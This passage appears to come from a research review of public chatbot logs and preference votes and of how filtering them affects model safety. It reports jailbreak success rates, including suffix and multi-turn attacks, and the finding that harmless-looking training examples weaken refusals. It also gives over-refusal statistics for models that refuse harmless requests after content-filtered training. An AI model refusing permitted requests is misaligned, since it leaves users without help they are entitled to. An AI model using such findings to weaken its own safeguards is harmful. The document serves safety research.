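This was SFT rather than preference training, so the model was not trained on the losing answers. Zheng and colleagues report only these two tests of the model, and neither measures refusals or how readily it writes explicit content.

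In Pasch's data, ethical refusals made up 2.7% of all replies. Multiplying the number of each type of reply by its win rate gives about 210 ethical refusals among 34,250 winning replies, or 0.6%. As a rough guess, then, keeping only the winners would cut the share of ethical refusals by about three quarters. The hobbyists' search of ShareGPT for phrases they disliked had a similar effect. The upvoted conversations came from other models and an earlier period, so the true reduction could be quite different.

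### How different judges affect safety

Ivison and colleagues made the most useful comparison. They started from Tülu 2 13B, an Ai2 model already trained with SFT, and used DPO to train a separate copy on each of 14 preference datasets. This table shows some of the results, along with one from a smaller experiment on part of UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 judged the replies.

| Preference data | Judge | Pairs | Safety score |
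|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 91.8 |
| HH-RLHF | Human annotators | 158,530 | 93.1 |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 60,908 | 91.9 |
| UltraFeedback, ShareGPT prompts only | GPT-4 | 19,948 | 87.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | The site's visitors | 20,465 | 67.3 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | The site's visitors | 34,269 | 58.1 |

The two Arena sets lowered the score far more than any of the other twelve. None of those twelve lowered it below 89.5, though several were much larger.

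The ShareGPT result helps separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the judge. ShareGPT's prompts also came from real chatbot users, but GPT-4 judged the replies, and the score fell by only 4.3 points, compared with 24.5 for the 2023 Arena votes. This suggests that the votes caused most of the drop. But ShareGPT contains very few sexual or otherwise flagged requests, so Arena's prompts may have contributed too. Training a second model on the same Arena pairs, with GPT-4 choosing the preferred replies, could settle this.

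The safety score averages XSTest and ToxiGen, which tests whether a model produces hateful text about groups of people. Neither measures how readily the models write erotica, although we would expect Arena's votes to encourage it.

The size of the drop in safety also depends on the training method. With PPO, the older method that relies on a reward model, the 2023 Arena data lowered the safety score from 91.8 to 79.4. That is still a large drop, but considerably smaller than the drop to 67.3.

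Developers can improve a chatbot's instruction following without Arena's votes. Training on either Arena set raised the score from 44.2 to about 51, one of the larger gains in the study, but UltraFeedback raised it slightly more, to 52.8, with no loss of safety.

### Changing the votes

Movva and colleagues tried to keep the useful votes and correct the harmful ones. They found the pairs that differed most clearly in whether the model refused, and swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 of them. When they trained a reward model on the edited data, its accuracy on a test of preferring safe answers rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, with no clear loss on other skills such as maths.

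Random guessing would score 25% on this test, so the reward model trained on the original votes had learned to rate unsafe answers above safe ones. Even after the correction, the reward model was wrong more than half the time. Movva and colleagues didn't use it to train a chatbot, so we don't know how much of the improvement would carry over to one.

The same votes also rank models on a public leaderboard, so they may influence developers who never train on them. When Movva and colleagues recalculated the rankings with the swapped votes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A company that wants to rank highly on the original leaderboard has an incentive to make its models refuse less.

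The pairs in which one model refuses include requests for help with crimes, but they can also include requests for harmless romance, like the one about the beekeepers. If a developer swaps the votes on all of these pairs, the model would learn to refuse both kinds of request. To avoid this, the developer has to decide which refusals were justified, and can't do that from the votes alone.

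## What do dataset makers filter out, and does filtering make models safer?

Some makers of open chat logs remove flagged conversations before publishing, and others keep them but label them. Developers who train on the logs often do their own filtering. In the most thorough experiment so far, removing the examples that a language model rated least safe made little difference to how often attacks on the trained models succeeded. Removing the examples that would change a model in much the same way as training on unsafe replies worked better, although many of these examples looked harmless.

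### What the makers leave out

For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues tried to remove only conversations with personal information. They kept low-quality ones so that the log would reflect what people really type, and they kept unsafe ones but labelled them.

The WildChat team also kept and labelled toxic conversations in its first release, but left them out of the openly licensed public version of the larger log. The full version probably isn't open to everyone, since Deshmukh and colleagues, who used it, thank one of WildChat's creators for help with access.

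Datasets of chats collected from shared links tend to keep toxic material. Yan and colleagues left it in ShareChat, which they released for non-commercial research only. *sharetrawl*, which extends ShareChat and had 244,484 conversations by September 2026, also includes toxic output. Anyone who downloads it must agree not to redistribute it and to delete conversations when the maintainers ask.

Researchers who use the logs filter them to suit their own questions. Deshmukh and colleagues added no toxicity filter because they wanted to see how people naturally use chatbots. They are releasing only their labels and conversation IDs, so other researchers have to fetch the text from WildChat, and anything WildChat has deleted at a user's request stays deleted.

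*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) studies failures in everyday use, so it excludes conversations tagged as adversarial or explicit and those in which the chatbot immediately refused. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) uses a stricter filter. It starts with the non-toxic part of WildChat and removes every conversation that mentions Monika or the other three *Doki Doki* characters, to exclude one prolific user's stories. This is simple and probably effective, but it would also remove unrelated conversations that mention someone called Monika.

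### Sexual content about minors and real people

A filter for explicit content can treat very different things alike. A love scene between two fictional adults harms nobody, but sexual content about children is illegal in many countries, even in fiction, and a sexual story about a real person can humiliate them.

The WildChat team treated content about minors separately. It removed 60,854 conversations, about 1.3% of the collection at that point, because OpenAI's classifier had flagged them for such content. Some of these may have been false alarms, and the classifier probably missed others. Zheng and colleagues print several sexual messages that an earlier version of the classifier missed, including one that is set in a classroom and gives no ages.

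None of these makers reports similarly removing sexual content about real people. The WildChat team used software to remove names, but its purpose was to protect users' privacy, and many celebrities' names remain. Matthew Broderick's name appears in one user's stories, and Gupta and colleagues mention a request for a character profile of the actress Pamela Anderson. These examples may not be sexual, but they show that the software doesn't reliably remove real people's names from stories. WildChat's users can ask the team to delete their data, but someone who appears in another person's story would first have to find out about it.

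A developer who wants to keep sexual fiction about adults but remove sexual content involving minors or real people therefore needs labels for the characters' ages and for real people. With only an "explicit" label, the developer can only keep or remove all the explicit content.

### How much does a filter miss?

Suppose that a developer removes the 57,724 English conversations in WildChat's first release that Gupta and colleagues' model marked as explicit. At the model's precision of 0.84, about 48,500 of them really were explicit, out of an estimated 70,300 among all 573,453 English conversations. The share of explicit conversations left after filtering is

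$$\frac{70{,}300 - 48{,}500}{573{,}453 - 57{,}724} = \frac{21{,}800}{515{,}729} \approx 4\%$$

The filter lowers the explicit share from about 12% to 4%, and also removes about 9,200 conversations that weren't explicit. The small test sample makes these figures uncertain. If the filter's true recall were 0.59 instead of 0.69, about 6.5% of the remaining conversations would be explicit, and if it were 0.79, about 2.5% would be.

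WildChat's own toxicity labels miss a similar amount of explicit content. Deshmukh and colleagues found that 8.5% of the longer English prompts were explicit, as were 3.3% of those labelled non-toxic. From their totals, I calculate that the labels missed about 56,000 of 218,000 explicit prompts, or about a quarter.

The problem is worse among story prompts, where 28.5% of those labelled non-toxic are explicit. Hamilton and Mimno also found stories with adult content in Olmo 3's training data, even though the model's developers had dropped WildChat conversations tagged as unsafe.

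Two filters together would catch more explicit conversations than either alone. If one missed 31% of them and the other 26%, and their mistakes were unrelated, 8% would get past both. In practice, both would probably miss many of the same conversations, such as politely worded requests, and each would add its own false alarms.

Removing explicit requests also removes refusals. Deshmukh and colleagues found that the logged chatbots refused about 23% of explicit prompts and 1.9% of the others. If those rates hold for all their story prompts, about 90% of the refusals are replies to explicit prompts, so a developer who drops those prompts removes most of the examples of declining to write erotica along with many examples of writing it.

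### Other ways to change the mix

Developers can limit how much any one person contributes without deciding what is harmful. Hicke and Tomlinson removed about a fifth of the public log by excluding the busiest addresses. In logs without user identifiers, developers can limit repeated text instead. After removing duplicates and conversations already in the first release, Suh and colleagues filtered out English conversations with frequently repeated wording. This filter reduced the remaining 1,016,665 conversations to 247,830, a cut of about three quarters.

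A per-user cap helps most when a few people wrote most of the unwanted material, but does little about explicit requests from thousands of people who each made one or two.

When a filter misses explicit requests, regenerating the replies with a new model can replace the original replies with refusals, but only if the new model declines such requests. A model that complies will write new erotica, possibly better written than the original, so the developer should first check how it handles these requests.

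Adding safety examples is the best-supported approach, since leaving them out of Tülu 3 did far more harm than including WildChat. It also seems to do little damage to other skills. When Ettinger and colleagues added up to 100,000 safety examples to a mixture of 100,000 reasoning examples, the average of nine test scores rose from 39.2 to 40.9. The AlpacaEval score rose from 19.0 to 33.0, perhaps because the original mixture had little ordinary conversation. One coding score, though, fell from 35.4 to 31.7.

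But safety examples can make a model refuse too much. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) points out that short requests beginning with words like "Write" or "Explain" appeared in its safety data almost only with refusals, so a model might learn to refuse short requests in general. To counter this, another model rewrote some of these requests as harmless ones with the same form. For example, a request to explain how to break a neighbour's lock could become one to explain how locks work.

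### Finding the examples that weaken refusals

A filter for unsafe content can't catch harmless-looking examples that weaken a model's refusals. In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) fine-tuned a model on 100 harmless examples, chosen because their effect on training resembled that of harmful ones. Attacks on that model succeeded more than 70% of the time, compared with 13% after training on 100 random examples. Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) built on this work in *Follow the Gradient*, where they tried to find such examples by their effect on the model.

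Many of the chosen examples were lists or maths questions. He, Xia and Henderson report that even lists and maths questions picked at random from Alpaca did more damage than ordinary random examples.

Both teams used gradients. An example's gradient describes how each of the model's weights would change if the model trained on it. If two examples have similar gradients, training on either one pushes the model in a similar direction, even if the texts have nothing in common. Reddy and colleagues' score is essentially the cosine similarity

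$$s(x) = \frac{g(x) \cdot g_u}{\lVert g(x) \rVert \, \lVert g_u \rVert}$$

where *g*(*x*) is the gradient of a training example and *g*ᵤ is the average gradient of a group of unsafe replies. Imagine a model with only two weights, and let *g*ᵤ be (3, 4). An example with gradient (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96, so training on it would do nearly the same thing as training on the unsafe replies. An example with gradient (4, −3) scores 0.

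Real models have too many weights to store a full gradient for every example. Reddy and colleagues therefore used a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, calculated gradients only for its last four blocks of layers, and compressed the results. This let them process all 939,343 examples in Tülu 3's fine-tuning data in about an hour on eight H100 chips. They sorted 43,469 unsafe replies from the SafeRLHF dataset into groups, compared each Tülu 3 example with them, and removed the 20% of examples with the highest scores. They call the remaining data SafeTulu.

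For comparison, they made three versions of the dataset: one with a random 20% removed, one filtered with their implementation of the earlier gradient method, and one filtered by content. For the content filter, Qwen 3 8B rated every example from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe), and they removed the 20% with the highest ratings. They trained each model three times on each version. This table gives the average success rate of an attack that adds automatically generated text to a harmful request.

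| Model | All of Tülu 3 | Random 20% removed | Content filter | Earlier gradient method | SafeTulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 35.3% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 49.0% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 7.0% |

SafeTulu did best on every model. The content filter made almost no difference to the three small models. It helped the largest one somewhat, but so did removing examples at random.

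A second attack leads up to the harmful request over several messages. SafeTulu lowered this attack's success rate by 3 to 7 points, but the attack still succeeded more than 36% of the time on every model. Filtering therefore makes these models somewhat harder to attack but doesn't make them safe. Reddy and colleagues tested general harmfulness rather than sexual content, so their results don't show whether SafeTulu makes a model less likely to write erotica.

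Gradients found with one model also may not always apply well to others. In a separate test, Reddy and colleagues checked whether the gradients of insecure code resembled those of the malicious answers that models gave after training on it. For a Mistral model, an insecure example scored higher than a secure one 86.5% of the time, where chance is 50%. For a Qwen model it was 60.4%, and this fell to 24.7% when they used Qwen to analyse Mistral's answers. SafeTulu did work on models from other families, however.

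### What the two filters removed

The content filter removed 28.2% of Tülu 3's WildChat conversations, and the gradient filter removed 18.7%. Each filter removed 20% of the data overall, so WildChat looks worse than average when judged by its content but slightly better when judged by its effect on training. This fits the Tülu 3 ablation, in which leaving out WildChat improved safety only a little.

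The gradient filter removed a WildChat conversation consisting of "hi" and a polite offer of help, but kept a mystery story in Filipino. These are only two examples, but they show that the method has little to do with whether a text is fiction or sounds dangerous. Ettinger and colleagues also cut back on greetings in WildChat, but they did so because the model behaved better with fewer of them in informal tests.

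Reddy and colleagues suggest that short, direct answers may teach a model to comply immediately. The gradient filter removed 19.4% of one set of school-style word problems but only 7.9% of NuminaMath, which has more elaborate solutions. The same effect could explain why maths questions from Alpaca weakened refusals in the 2024 study, while competition mathematics did almost no harm in the study by Aliev and colleagues. But Reddy and colleagues stress that these patterns are only suggestive. The removed examples weren't consistently shorter, and in WildChat they were slightly longer.

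Both filters also removed many of the examples meant to teach refusals. The content filter took out 44.3% of WildGuardMix and 32.8% of WildJailbreak, two of Tülu 3's safety collections, partly because the rating model's input included the harmful prompt as well as the safe reply. The gradient filter removed similar shares (41.0% and 39.4%), yet the models became safer. It may matter which refusals remain. In the examples Reddy and colleagues print, the gradient filter removed a one-line apology and kept a refusal that offered a legal alternative.

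### When heavier filtering makes things worse

Reddy and colleagues also varied how much they removed before training Llama 3.2 1B. The table shows the success rate of the first attack.

| Share of data removed | Content filter | Gradient filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

Removing 40% of the data with either filter left the model no safer than removing none. Reddy and colleagues think that each filter eventually runs out of harmful examples and starts to remove ones that support safety. They put that point at about 10% of the data for the content filter and somewhere after 20% for the gradient filter.

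For the content filter, there is probably a simpler explanation. When many examples had the same rating, the team chose among them at random. The filter removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of seven very different collections of maths, code, science and tables, which is what we would expect if nearly everything in them was rated 0 and the team had to draw from the zeros to reach 20%. If *q* is the share of all examples rated above 0, then

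$$q + 0.155\,(1 - q) = 0.20$$

which gives a *q* of about 5%. So roughly three quarters of the examples that the content filter removed were probably a random selection of ones rated completely safe. The same calculation suggests that the rating model objected to only about 15% of the WildChat conversations, not 28.2%.

If this is right, the 5% row is the fairest test of the content filter, and the success rate there fell by only 1.7 points, which could be due to chance. Removing examples with visibly unsafe content seems to do little for this kind of safety, at least in a dataset as clean as Tülu 3. Filtering could have a different effect on a raw log with much more explicit or harmful material, but nobody seems to have run the same experiment on one.

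The increase at 40% is also uncertain, with standard errors of about two points. The team didn't test removing a random 40%, so we can't tell how much of the increase comes from having less data.

### What filtering costs

Filtering by toxicity labels removes a lot of harmless fiction. Of Deshmukh and colleagues' 275,635 story prompts, WildChat labels 67.9% as toxic, while their model marks only 43.5% as explicit. Dropping every prompt labeled toxic would remove about 92,000 that aren't explicit, or 59% of the non-explicit prompts. Some of these presumably contain violence or hateful language that a developer would want to remove anyway, but others may be ordinary crime stories or comedies with some swearing.

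This could make a model worse at writing fiction, especially dark fiction, but there is no direct evidence either way. Reddy and colleagues found that SafeTulu mostly preserved scores for knowledge, maths, coding and following instructions, but they did not test creative writing. Researchers could test this by training one model on all of WildChat's stories and another on only those without a toxicity label, then asking readers to compare the models' stories without knowing which model wrote each one.

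Content filtering may also increase over-refusal. On a test of harmless requests that sound harmful, Llama 3.1 8B refused 68.6% after training on all of Tülu 3 and 73.5% after training on the content-filtered version. For Olmo 2 1B, the rate rose from 49.5% to 57.3%. A plausible reason is that the filter removed helpful answers about sensitive subjects, since under the rating instructions even a passing mention of a stressful topic counts against an example. SafeTulu's rates stayed within four points of the unfiltered ones. Removing data at random changed the rates by up to nine points, so these differences could be partly due to chance.

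Deleting toxic conversations from a dataset also makes it harder to build programs that detect them. Zheng and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B as a moderation classifier on about 1,000 flagged messages in each of five categories and some ordinary conversations. On their test of messages that OpenAI's classifier had missed, its score rose from 0.35 to 0.65, close to GPT-4's 0.71. Lin and colleagues also relied on unfiltered conversations from the Vicuna website to build ToxicChat. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping the flagged conversations in a separate file and using them to train the classifier but not the chatbot.
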